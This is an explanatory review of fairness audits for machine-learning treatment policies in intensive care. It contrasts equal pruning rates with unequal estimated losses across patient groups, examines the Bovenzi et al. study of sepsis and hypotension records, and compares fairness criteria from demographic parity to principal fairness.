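# Fairness audits of machine-learning treatment policies: equal pruning rates and equal downstream harm

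## Treatment policies, pruning and the two kinds of fairness measure

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's condition to a treatment or recommendation. Hospitals have long written such rules as guidelines, and researchers now also use machine learning to derive them from medical records. Some of these learning methods prune, meaning they remove treatment options, treatment steps or patient records that an algorithm judges poor or unsafe. The pruning rate is the share of a group's options, steps or records that the method removes.

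A fairness audit compares what a policy does, or what it leads to, across patient groups defined by a protected attribute, such as race, sex, age or insurance type. The two comparisons can give different results. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) discarded intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure at similar rates across racial groups, but an estimated loss differed between Black and white patients.

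### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a 64-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis, a severe infection that has begun to damage her organs. Her blood pressure is falling. The staff can give her intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Every few hours they have to decide how much of each to give.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, describes her stay in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state summarizes her condition at one moment. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, used 48 variables to sort each four-hour interval into one of 750 typical conditions, and added one state for death and one for discharge. An action is what the staff do in the next four hours. Tang and colleagues combined five levels of fluid (none,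 under 500 mL, 500 mL to 1 liter, 1 to 2 liters, and more than 2 liters) with five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward is a number that scores the outcome: +100 if the patient left the hospital alive, −100 if she died there, and 0 at every step before that.

The algorithm uses thousands of recorded stays to estimate a value for each pair of state and action. The value is the total reward to expect if the staff take that action now and choose well afterwards. If later rewards count as much as early ones, a value of 40 on this scale corresponds to a 70 percent chance of survival, since 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. The simplest policy picks the action with the highest value in each state. Tang and colleagues preferred to return a short list of near-equivalent actions and leave the final choice to the clinician or the patient. With a tolerance of 5 percent, half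 of the states had more than one acceptable action.

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 96,000 US sepsis patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Its successors have kept much of the design, and *medR* (2026) still uses 25 dose combinations. Few such systems have been used in patient care. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, an overview of 34 systematic reviews, rated the clinical maturity of AI tools for intensive care in general as low to intermediate. Most claims about whom a learned policy would help or hurt are therefore estimates from old records.

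### Three operations called pruning

In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) present a method for learning treatment policies from sepsis records. Survival at 90 days is the outcome that matters, but it is observed only once per patient, and late. Blood lactate and the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, are available throughout the stay but are only loosely related to survival. The method therefore uses all of these signals to discard actions, then survival alone to choose among the rest.

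To decide which actions to discard, the algorithm first learns to score each action on survival and on four short-term changes in SOFA and lactate. It then draws many random weightings of those five scores and samples an action under each, favoring actions with high scores. It keeps every action sampled at least once and discards the rest. An action that scores poorly under every weighting is therefore rarely kept.

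In Shirali and colleagues' analysis of records from 20,912 intensive-care stays, light pruning reduced the 25 possible actions to an average of 19.7, moderate pruning to 11.6 and strict pruning to 4.1. The remaining actions included the doctor's actual choice 94.7 percent of the time under light pruning, 83.3 percent under moderate and 49.4 percent under strict. Moderate pruning mostly removed extreme doses and odd combinations, such as a little fluid with a large dose of vasopressor.

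Action pruning harms a patient when it removes the best option for her and no remaining option is nearly as good. This may happen more often in some groups than in others. Tang and colleagues found fewer near-equivalent actions in sicker states than in healthier ones, so a group that reaches intensive care sicker may lose more from the same amount of pruning. The signals used to prune actions may also suit some patients poorly. Shirali and colleagues warn that using SOFA as the sole reward may introduce bias in specific populations.

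A study can prune actions without calling it pruning. Tang and colleagues removed from each state any action that clinicians had taken there fewer than five times, because so few cases can't support a useful estimate. The precaution is sensible, but it disadvantages patients for whom the rare action was the right one.

**Withholding steps judged unsafe.** Treatment for sepsis can itself make a patient worse. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a model to identify treatments to avoid rather than the best one. They define a dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. They propose limiting how often a policy may choose a treatment, based on the risk that it leads to a dead-end or to immediate death. If that risk exceeds 80 percent, the policy should choose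 the treatment no more than 20 percent of the time. They estimate that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival.

*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for use outside the hospital, in care coordination for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The method withholds steps in care coordination whenever the patient's predicted risk passes a threshold. In both settings, the person at risk is clearly the patient who needed a step and did not get it.

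**Dropping patient records before retraining.** Deleting patient records can harm future patients, because the next version of the policy is trained on the records that remain. It doesn't affect the treatment of the patients in the deleted records, who left the hospital years ago. The patients harmed may belong to a different group from those whose records were deleted.

It is hard to guess whether pruning records will help or harm. Some records can mislead a model trained on them. Doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient is dying and care has turned to comfort, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records have no label separating these cases from recoveries. *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025) gives direct evidence that deletion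 can help. Its experiment kept the training set at 300 records while raising the share from patients who had not followed their prescribed treatment from 0 to 90 percent. Predictions got worse, and the gaps between Black and non-Black patients widened. Removing such records improved the model's performance.

In image recognition, however, *DRoP* (2024) reports that existing methods for discarding training examples often widen the accuracy gaps between classes, sometimes while average accuracy stays high. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan (2026) instead added intensive-care records from other sources, which improved fairness in some cases and reduced it in others. The number of records a group loses is therefore a poor predictor of what its future members will gain or lose.

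Engineers also use "pruning" to mean deleting parts of a neural network to make it smaller, as in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022). This can also affect groups unequally, but it doesn't remove treatments or records.

### Potential outcomes and treatment effects

A claim that pruning hurt someone compares what happened with what would have happened without it. Statisticians make this comparison exact with potential outcomes. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) sets them out for the simplest case, in which an outcome is either good (1) or bad (0). Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and the treatment effect for that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). The treatment helps the patient if the effect is +1 and harms her if it is −1. If the effect is 0, the treatment makes no difference, because she would do well either way or badly either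 way.

Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment. A randomized trial can still estimate the average effect by comparing similar people with and without the treatment, but that average can hide harm to some patients. In an example from Kallus, all four combinations of Y(0) and Y(1) are equally common in a population, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment harms a quarter of the people.

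Downstream harm is how much the algorithm's action worsens patients' outcomes compared with a stated alternative. The choice of alternative affects the result. If an algorithm rules out a dose that no doctor would have given, patients are no worse off than under ordinary care, but they may be worse off than under the best possible care.

### Rate measures and outcome-based measures

A rate measure is a fairness measure that an auditor can compute from the algorithm's actions without knowing what happened to the patients. One example is the pruning rate in each group. Demographic parity is a criterion based on rate measures, and it requires that every group receive an action at the same rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a similar criterion from US employment law, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's. *Bi-Level Contextual Bandits for Individualized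 Resource Allocation under Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites this rule as a standard for group fairness.

An outcome-based measure uses what happened to patients, or an estimate of what would have happened. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, make nearly the same distinction between action fairness and outcome fairness. They note that a training program can admit two groups equally but help one less if its members lack transport or have children to look after. In the program they analyzed, one demographic group had a nearly 20 percent lower probability of getting an internship than another.

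*Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (2026) measures the gap in access between groups separately from the gap in outcomes. The paper deals with choosing a few people in a network to receive something whose benefits spread to their neighbors. A designer may have to choose between the two kinds of fairness. For example, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) sets group-specific safety thresholds that either equalize how many steps remain available or cap the harm among those steps.

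The two measures can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, two groups have 1,000 patients each, and an algorithm withholds a treatment from 200 patients in each group who would otherwise have received it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who lose the treatment | 200 | 200 |
| Pruning rate | 20% | 20% |
| Treatment would have harmed | 60 | 20 |
| Treatment would have helped | 20 | 60 |
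| Treatment would have made no difference | 120 | 120 |
| Net result of pruning | 40 better off | 40 worse off |

In group A, pruning prevents harm to 60 patients but deprives 20 of a benefit, so 40 more patients do well than would have without it. In group B, it prevents harm to 20 and deprives 60 of a benefit, so 40 fewer do well. Rate measures show no disparity, since the pruning rates are identical. An outcome-based measure that pooled all 2,000 patients would also show none, because the gain in A cancels the loss in B. Only a comparison of outcomes by group shows the gap of 8 percentage points, from a gain of 4 in A and a loss of 4 in B.

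Correcting the problem can make the rate measure look worse. If the hospital gives the treatment back to the 200 patients in group B, that group's loss disappears, but the pruning rates become 20 percent and 0 percent. A rule requiring equal rates would forbid this correction. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a related case in which a treatment raises a patient's utility from −0.4 to 0 if she escapes side effects and lowers it to −0.8 if she does not. Treatment helps, on average, only patients with at least an even chance of escaping side effects. Treating more of the minority group to equalize the shares treated then means treating patients with lower chances, who are left worse off on average.

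The table also contains information that no hospital could have. Suppose that half of the 120 unaffected patients in group A would do well either way. A perfect trial among the 200 patients would then show 120 good outcomes without the treatment and 80 with it. This would establish a net loss of 40 good outcomes, but not that the treatment would harm 60 patients and help 20. By the bounds that Kallus derived, and with no further information about the patients, the number harmed could be anywhere from 40 to 120.

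An audit of a pruning method therefore has to settle three questions. The first is whether to compare pruning rates or outcomes, whether to do so for the patients in the records or for those the retrained policy will treat, and against which alternative. The second is whether the data are sufficient for that comparison, since each record contains only the outcome of the care the patient received. The third is how to test for fairness when the audit covers several protected attributes at once and some groups are small.

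## Intensive-care records: similar pruning rates, unequal estimated losses

Bovenzi and colleagues searched the records of a Boston hospital for poor treatment decisions. They scored each patient's care against the usual practice of the hospital's clinicians, removed the worst-scoring half of the records, and retrained their model on the rest. They compared demographic groups by how many records each group lost and by how far the group's care fell short of the action the model rated best. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and in the proceedings of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) symposium in May 2025.

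### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward, such as Tang and colleagues' points for survival. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain recorded decisions, which is useful because experts rarely list all their goals. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, give the example of a doctor who says she uses a vasopressor to raise blood pressure. She may not mention that she also keeps the dose low because of the drug's risks. An algorithm can infer both goals from many of her decisions.

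According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that clinicians' recorded actions are optimal or nearly so and follow one coherent reward. If the records contain many poor decisions, the algorithm will infer a reward that partly justifies them.

Researchers have tried to filter out poor decisions. *Smart Imitator* describes early methods that copied everything clinicians did, and later ones that copied only actions that led to good outcomes. Because a patient can survive poor care or die despite good care, Bovenzi and colleagues filtered by agreement with other clinicians instead of by outcome. They removed whole stays because they reasoned that a stay with a few detectable mistakes probably contains others that the model can't detect.

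Many different rewards can explain the same decisions. Bovenzi and colleagues chose among them with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that reproduces the observed pattern of care while assuming as little else as possible. Under this model, the probability of a course of treatment rises exponentially with its total reward. If two courses are otherwise alike, clinicians should choose one worth 1 point more about 2.7 times as often as the other. The model therefore allows for mistakes, but those that lose a lot of reward should be rare.

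### Data and learned reward

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019. Bovenzi and colleagues selected 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis. White patients made up 86 percent of the hypotension group, which also included 349 Black, 174 Asian and 122 Hispanic patients. The study left out American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who together made up less than 1 percent of the data.

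For each disease, a clustering algorithm sorted patients' conditions into 200 typical states. The hypotension states combine 14 measurements, including lactate, liver enzymes, urine output and a coma score. The sepsis states use only five: heart rate, mean blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed. Bovenzi and colleagues replaced each missing measurement with the patient's last recorded value or, if there was none, with a normal value that physicians had recommended. A patient whose lactate had not yet been measured therefore counts as having normal lactate.

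For hypotension, the possible actions are no treatment, vasopressors, a rapid single dose of epinephrine, or both drugs together. For sepsis, they are no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids (anti-inflammatory steroids), antibiotics, and drugs that act on the blood vessels. Neither list includes intravenous fluid, which Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez included in their study of hypotension. A patient who received only fluid presumably counts as untreated.

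The algorithm used these data to give every state a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards for hypotension make broad medical sense. High lactate and high liver enzymes are both signs of organ dysfunction. Average lactate was 4.53 mmol/L in the 25 lowest-rated states and 1.95 in the 25 highest-rated, and liver enzymes were more than three times as high in the lowest-rated states.

The sepsis reward is harder to defend. After pruning, patients in the 25 highest-rated states were on average breathing pure oxygen, which doctors give to people whose lungs are failing (room air is about 21 percent oxygen). Either the data for this variable are faulty, or the reward tracks something other than health. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez asked a clinician to inspect the reward they had learned, who could separate the parts that made sense from likely artifacts. Bovenzi and colleagues instead compared the states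 with normal clinical ranges.

### The deviation score

To score a decision, the method asks which states each action tends to lead to next. The expected reward of an action is the average reward of those states, weighted by how likely each one is. For every step t of a stay, let r_opt(t) be the expected reward of the action the model rates best, and r_sel(t) that of the action the clinician selected. Over a stay of n steps, the deviation score is

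C = ( ∏ e^(r_sel(t) − r_opt(t)) )^(1/n)

The score is e raised to the arithmetic mean of the differences, which equals the geometric mean of their exponentials. A stay in which the clinician always chose the best-rated action scores 1, and larger shortfalls bring the score closer to 0. The following four-step stay is hypothetical.

| Step | Expected reward of best-rated action | Expected reward of selected action | Difference |
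|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The differences add up to −0.40, so the average is −0.10 and C = e^(−0.10), or about 0.905.

Because the score is an average, a serious mistake can have little effect on it in a long stay. Suppose another patient stays for 40 steps and receives the best-rated action at all but one, where the difference is −1.2. Her average is −0.03 and her score is 0.970, so her record ranks above the four-step stay even though it contains a much worse decision. The score also covers only the next step, so a treatment that makes a patient briefly worse and then better can lose points for the decline and gain none for the improvement.

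Bovenzi and colleagues also tried ranking stays by their likelihood under the learned policy, but found that this handled deviations poorly. This may be because the formula, as printed, counts only the steps at which the clinician followed the policy. Each of those steps can only lower the likelihood, so a clinician who never followed the policy would get the highest possible score.

They used the deviation score to remove the worst-scoring 50 percent of stays, then ran the algorithm again on the rest. They also tested keeping 20 and 80 percent, and removing half of the stays at random. In hypotension, removing stays by score raised the average level of one liver enzyme in the lowest-rated states by 413 units per liter, while random removal raised it by 18. The states rated lowest after removal by score therefore reflected more severe illness. The average reward of the highest-rated states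 barely changed, rising by 0.01 with removal by score and falling by 0.01 with random removal.

### Group comparisons

The method always removes half of the stays, so the overall pruning rate is fixed and only the rates within groups can vary. Bovenzi and colleagues tested for differences by race, insurance, language and marital status in each disease. The only difference they found was that Hispanic patients with sepsis were more likely than others to have their records pruned (p < 0.05). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not differ. The paper gives significance levels but not each group's pruning rate, so readers can't tell how close to equal the rates were.

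The other comparison used expected reward loss, the average gap between the best-rated action and the selected one. This time the model scored the actions with the reward it had learned after pruning. In sepsis, the losses did not differ significantly by any attribute, even though pruning was higher for Hispanic patients. In hypotension, the losses differed by race, insurance and marital status.

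| Attribute | Pruning rate, hypotension | Reward loss, hypotension | Pruning rate, sepsis | Reward loss, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No difference found | p = 0.036 | Higher for Hispanic patients | No difference found |
| Insurance | No difference found | p = 0.007 | No difference found | No difference found |
| Language | No difference found | No difference found | No difference found | No difference found |
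| Marital status | No difference found | p = 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No difference found | No difference found |

These p-values come from analysis of variance, which tests whether any of several groups differs from the others. Bovenzi and colleagues mention no correction for running the test on four attributes in two diseases. In their follow-up pairwise comparisons, the loss was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for white patients (p = 0.026), and 0.0111 larger for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. Single patients had larger losses than divorced patients (by 0.0119), married patients (0.0138) and widowed patients (0.0159).

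All of these gaps are small on the scale of the reward. The 25 best and 25 worst hypotension states have average rewards of 0.77 and −0.81, so the Black–white gap is about 0.6 percent of the difference between them. A small gap at every step could still add up over a stay, but nobody can say what it would amount to. Values in Tang and colleagues' model can be converted into chances of survival because the designers tied the reward to survival. A reward learned from behavior can't be converted this way. Bovenzi and colleagues also don't report the average loss for each group, which would at least show whether a gap of 0.0098 is a small part of a typical loss or most of it.

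### Contradictions in the paper

The paper is inconsistent about which condition has the racial gap. In the introduction, Bovenzi and colleagues write that pruning raised rewards uniformly for hypotension patients but unevenly for sepsis patients, with Black patients gaining significantly more than white patients. In the results, the discussion and the table of significance levels, they report the gap for hypotension and none for sepsis. Hypotension is almost certainly correct, because the results also include the test statistics.

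The table and the text also conflict on two attributes. The text reports a difference in loss by insurance (p = 0.007) but none by language, while the table shows no difference by insurance and two stars (p < 0.01) for language. A p-value of 0.007 would get two stars, so someone most likely swapped the two columns.

The sign of the loss is inconsistent too. The printed formula subtracts the selected action's value from the best action's, so a poor choice gives a positive number, but the discussion describes Black patients' loss as "more negative". The published differences fit the discussion if losses are negative and each difference is the second group minus the first, with the groups in alphabetical order. Then all five pairwise results match the direction that Bovenzi and colleagues describe.

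A more serious problem is that the paper describes the loss in two ways that can give different values. The methods section describes it as the distance between what clinicians did and what the retrained model rates best, while the discussion describes it as the change in a patient's accumulated reward from before pruning to after. A patient whose care always matched the model's advice has a loss of zero under the first definition, but her accumulated reward can still change because retraining gives new scores to the states she passed through.

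Bovenzi and colleagues posted the preprint on 7 November 2024, and its record lists no revision. The summary of the AMIA version on co-author José Roberto Tello Ayala's website doesn't mention demographic groups, so it doesn't settle these points. The racial or insurance gap is worth checking against the text in the proceedings before citing it.

### Explanations for the gaps

Bovenzi and colleagues interpret a larger loss as more room for improvement. On this view, Black patients with hypotension would benefit more than white patients from the treatment most clinicians favor, which suggests that Black patients currently receive worse care. The authors note that this agrees with earlier research on racial disparities in health care.

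One suggested explanation for the marital-status result is that a spouse can speak up for a patient and so improve their care. Widowed and divorced patients don't have a spouse either, but they tend to be older, and may get more attention from staff or have other relatives to speak for them. Age may also explain the insurance result, since patients on Medicare are older and more often disabled than those on Medicaid. The database does not identify private insurance, which further limits the insurance comparison.

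Bovenzi and colleagues attribute the absence of gaps in sepsis to its clearer guidelines, especially on giving antibiotics quickly, which leave less room for bias. Many intensive-care units, by contrast, have no protocol for hypotension. This explanation is plausible, but noise could also have made real differences between groups harder to detect. The rewards learned for sepsis varied widely between the first and second rounds of training in several runs, and part of that variation may be noise. The paper concludes that departing from consensus harms all sepsis patients equally, but failing to find a difference does not establish that the harm is equal.

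The explanation also creates a difficulty for the method, which measures departures from consensus, because the demographic gaps appeared in the disease where consensus is weaker. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez write that several guidelines for hypotension exist but that there is no widespread consensus on how to apply them. Some of the decisions that count as deviations may therefore reflect reasonable disagreement among doctors. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a clear consensus is a limitation.

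### Equal pruning rates with unequal losses

The two comparisons measure nearly the same thing, although they look like a contrast between what an algorithm does and what happens to patients. The deviation score C is e raised to minus the average loss, so ranking stays by C is the same as ranking them by loss. The pruning rate reflects whether a stay falls in the worse half, while the expected reward loss measures how large the shortfall is. The only other difference is that pruning uses the reward learned from all the records, and the later comparison uses the retrained one.

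A cutoff can hide differences in the size of losses. Suppose half of the patients in each of two groups have a loss of 0.02. The other half have a loss of 0.06 in group A and 0.10 in group B. With a cutoff of 0.04, the method removes 50 percent of each group's records, but the average loss is 0.04 in group A and 0.06 in group B. The same pattern would appear in the study if Black patients were no more likely than white patients to have a poorly rated stay, but their poorly rated stays were worse.

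The two tests also differ in sensitivity. Comparing averages uses each patient's exact score, while comparing pruning rates uses only whether that score is above or below the cutoff. A modest difference between groups may therefore be detectable in the averages but not in the rates. This could account for part of the contrast, since the hypotension group had only 349 Black patients.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of pruning. The loss describes how clinicians treated patients between 2008 and 2019, before any pruning. If Black patients' care differed more from the consensus, the gap could have been just as large with a model trained on all the records. To attribute the gap to pruning, an auditor would have to compute each group's loss with and without pruning. The random-removal test would be a useful control, but Bovenzi and colleagues used it only to compare patient states in hypotension.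 They report no demographic results from that test or for the other pruning levels.

Downstream harm would be a separate quantity, the difference in patients' outcomes between care under a policy trained on the pruned records and care under one trained on all the records. No patient has received care under either policy.

### Consensus as the standard of good care

The model learned what counts as good care from the same clinicians whose decisions it was then used to evaluate. As a result, it can reveal only some kinds of unequal treatment, and it can rate good care as bad.

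| What clinicians do | Estimated loss | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give a minority group worse care than other patients in the same recorded state | Larger for the minority | Larger for the minority |
| Give everyone the same treatment, which suits the minority less well | No difference | Larger for the minority |
| Correctly adjust treatment to an unrecorded condition that is more common in the minority | Larger for the minority | None |

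The first row is the case Bovenzi and colleagues have in mind. The model is not given patients' race, and most of the records come from white patients, so the consensus largely reflects how clinicians treat white patients. If nearly all clinicians undertreated Black patients, their treatment would still depart from that consensus, except in any state where most of the patients are Black, because there undertreatment would be the norm.

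In the second row, nearly all clinicians share a habit that harms one group more than others. For example, they might start a drug too late for everyone, when older patients are less able to withstand the delay. The model treats the habit as correct, so the estimated loss is near zero for every group. More records from the same clinicians would not help because they would show the same habit.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses the third row. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both this paper and the pruning study. In the paper's example, treatment A is right for the 25 percent of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is right for everyone else. Doctors choose correctly every time, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Inverse reinforcement learning may then rate B as the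 better treatment and classify a quarter of the doctors' decisions as mistakes. A consensus-based pruning method could discard exactly those records.

This could produce a false disparity. Suppose, in the same example, that 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of another have low blood pressure, and that each apparent mistake adds a loss of 0.05 on the learned scale. The estimated losses are then 0.01 and 0.02. The gap of 0.01 is about as large as the one between Black and white patients in the study, even though every patient in the example received the right treatment.

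The hypotension states include blood pressure but omit much else. The states consist of vital signs and laboratory values, with no record of earlier treatment. Two sepsis patients may therefore be in the same state even if one received antibiotics an hour ago and the other has had none. Giving nothing now may be right for the first patient and wrong for the second. Missing test results are also replaced with normal values, so if staff order a test less often for some group, its members will look healthier than they are.

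Benac and colleagues offer a way to gauge how much information may be missing from a dataset. Their algorithm learns a shared reward from the recorded data, then holds it fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments, separate for each patient's stay, that would make the clinicians' actions look optimal. Large adjustments are a reason to use the dataset cautiously. But the approach assumes that the clinicians were close to optimal. Biased care would also require large adjustments, so the method can't distinguish a biased doctor from one who knew something the dataset leaves out.

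Even with complete records, the size of a loss would depend on which reward the algorithm selected. Two rewards can favor the same action in every state and still assign different losses to the alternatives. One might give a loss of 0.02 for delaying a vasopressor and 0.06 for giving it needlessly, and another might reverse those numbers. If delays are more common in one group and needless doses in the other, the choice of reward determines which group appears worse off. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many rewards fit any given policy, but argue that the rewards before and after pruning must differ because the recommended policy changed. This supports their claim that pruning changed the model, but it doesn't establish that the losses are the right size.

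They also warn that a poor initial model will remove the wrong records and so make the next model worse. They propose running the algorithm from several random starting points and removing only the stays that score badly every time. Another option is to prune in several rounds, removing fewer stays in each. Either change would make the selection more stable but would not help with an error that most clinicians share.

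### Comparison with patient outcomes

Bovenzi and colleagues report two checks on whether their score tracks how patients fared. In the first, they sorted the stays into ten groups by score and compared the reward of the state in which each stay ended. The lowest-scoring stays tended to end in worse states. For sepsis, the end state generally improved as the score rose, while for hypotension it leveled off above the bottom 20 percent. This is weak support because the decision scores and the end-state comparison both use the same kind of learned reward.

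The other check used in-hospital death, which does not depend on the learned reward. Mortality did not differ significantly between pruned and retained stays in either hypotension (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). If the score identified seriously harmful care, one would expect more deaths among the pruned stays, although differences in how sick the patients were could hide such a link. Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is a crude measure and that care can be worse without being fatal. They suggest that future work examine length of hospital stay and whether patients' vital signs returned to normal.

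## Theory: which fairness criteria apply when treatment effects differ

An audit could compare many quantities across groups besides pruning rates and reward losses. Most proposed fairness criteria require equality between groups, either among all patients or only among those with the same outcome, expected benefit or response to treatment. The choice of criterion matters most when a treatment helps one group more than another.

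In the formulas below, an algorithm either allows a patient a treatment (D = 1) or prunes it (D = 0). A is the patient's group, and Y is the outcome (1 if good, 0 if bad). As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes the patient would have with and without the treatment.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires that

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

for any two groups a and b. The formula conditions only on group membership, so a pruning policy passes if its pruning rate is the same in every group. *FairITR* (2026) extends the criterion to policies with more than two treatments by requiring every option to be equally likely in every group. It justifies this by a principle of equal treatment, also found in US credit law, under which access to opportunities should not depend on sex or race.

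Parity makes most sense when everyone would want the same decision. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where one decision is clearly preferable and nothing else is relevant to the choice. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) considers it most relevant when the treatment effect has the same sign in every group, even if its size differs. The paper's counterexample is an employment office that assigns people to vocational training or language courses. Foreigners gain more from the language courses and natives from the training. Equal shares in each program would put some native speakers in courses they don't need and prolong their unemployment.

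*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) proposes two conditions for enforcing parity. The differences that would otherwise lead to unequal decisions must come from unjust circumstances, and equal rates must at least not harm the group that is already worse off. The earlier example of a treatment with side effects fails the second condition. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) traces the problem to the implicit assumption behind parity that a positive decision is good for everyone, and favors a maximin rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

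Parity also does not limit who gets the treatment within each group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but choose them less carefully. An equivalent pruning algorithm would remove the worst 20 percent of options for white patients and a random 20 percent for Black patients. This could happen by accident if the model had too few records from Black patients to score their options accurately.

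### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equalized odds compares patients who had the same outcome. It requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) to be the same in every group, for both y = 1 and y = 0. A pruning policy meets this criterion if survivors lost the treatment at the same rate in every group, and patients who died also lost it at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies to only one outcome. In university admissions, for example, it requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of admission in every group.

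Bian and colleagues use "equal opportunity" in a second sense. They call a policy fair if patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. A policy can meet this criterion by ignoring the protected attribute.

Equalized odds suits predictions that don't affect the outcome, but a treatment is meant to change it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a model that perfectly predicts which students would fail an exam without a tutor. Anyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys rated high-risk then pass. Measured against the exam results, these correct predictions look like false alarms, and the model appears biased against boys. The same happens if both sexes attend but the tutor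 helps only boys. In a hospital, patients saved by a treatment can look as though they never needed it.

### Counterfactual equalized odds

Coston and colleagues replace the observed outcome with the outcome without treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds requires

Counterfactual equalized odds requires P(D = 1 | Y(0) = y, A = a) to be the same in every group, for y = 0 and y = 1.

Counterfactual equalized odds was designed for risk predictions, but it also applies to pruning. It requires that pruning remove treatment from the same share of each group among patients who would do badly without it, and also among patients who would do well without it. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) relaxes the criterion by allowing small gaps between groups, up to a limit set in advance.

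In a simulation by Coston and colleagues, a standard correction that equalizes error rates on observed outcomes made a risk model underrate need more, especially in the group that already received less treatment. They generated 100,000 cases in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome without treatment, about 40 percent. Treatment cut that risk by nine-tenths in both groups, but 71 percent of one group had received it and only 40 percent of the other. Before the correction, the model predicted untreated risk equally accurately for both groups. Among people who would have done badly without treatment, the correction raised the average shortfall in the risk score from 0.50 in both groups to 0.58 in the often-treated group and 0.64 in the other.

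They also prove that equality on observed outcomes implies equality on untreated outcomes only under a balance condition, which they consider unlikely to hold in practice. The condition generally fails if one group receives more treatment than another at the same level of risk.

The choice of outcome also affects which people a system misses. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which families to investigate. At the current rate of investigation, a model trained on observed outcomes would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which the county later removed a child from home. A model that predicts the risk if a family is not investigated would have screened out 27 percent of them.

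### Principal fairness

Of the patients who would die without a treatment, some would survive with it and others would die anyway. Counterfactual equalized odds puts them in the same category. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separate them by conditioning on both potential outcomes. Principal fairness requires

Principal fairness requires the probability of treatment, P(D = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), A = a), to be the same in every group for each of the four combinations of the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0).

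The idea is that a decision-maker should not discriminate between people whom the decision would affect in the same way. A pruning policy passes if it withdraws treatment from the same share of each group within each of four types of patient: those the treatment would save, those it would harm, those who would survive either way, and those who would die either way.

Imai and Jiang give an example in which a judge decides whether to detain people before trial. Each group has 500 arrestees.

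| When the person would commit a new crime | Share detained, both groups | Number in group A | Number in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 80% | 150 | 100 |
| Only if released | 50% | 140 | 160 |
| Only if detained | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Never | 20% | 150 | 200 |

Principal fairness holds because the detention rate for each type is the same in both groups. But group A has more people of the first type, so the judge detains 50 percent of group A and 44 percent of group B, and demographic parity fails. Counterfactual equalized odds also fails because, among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 66 percent in group A and 62 percent in group B.

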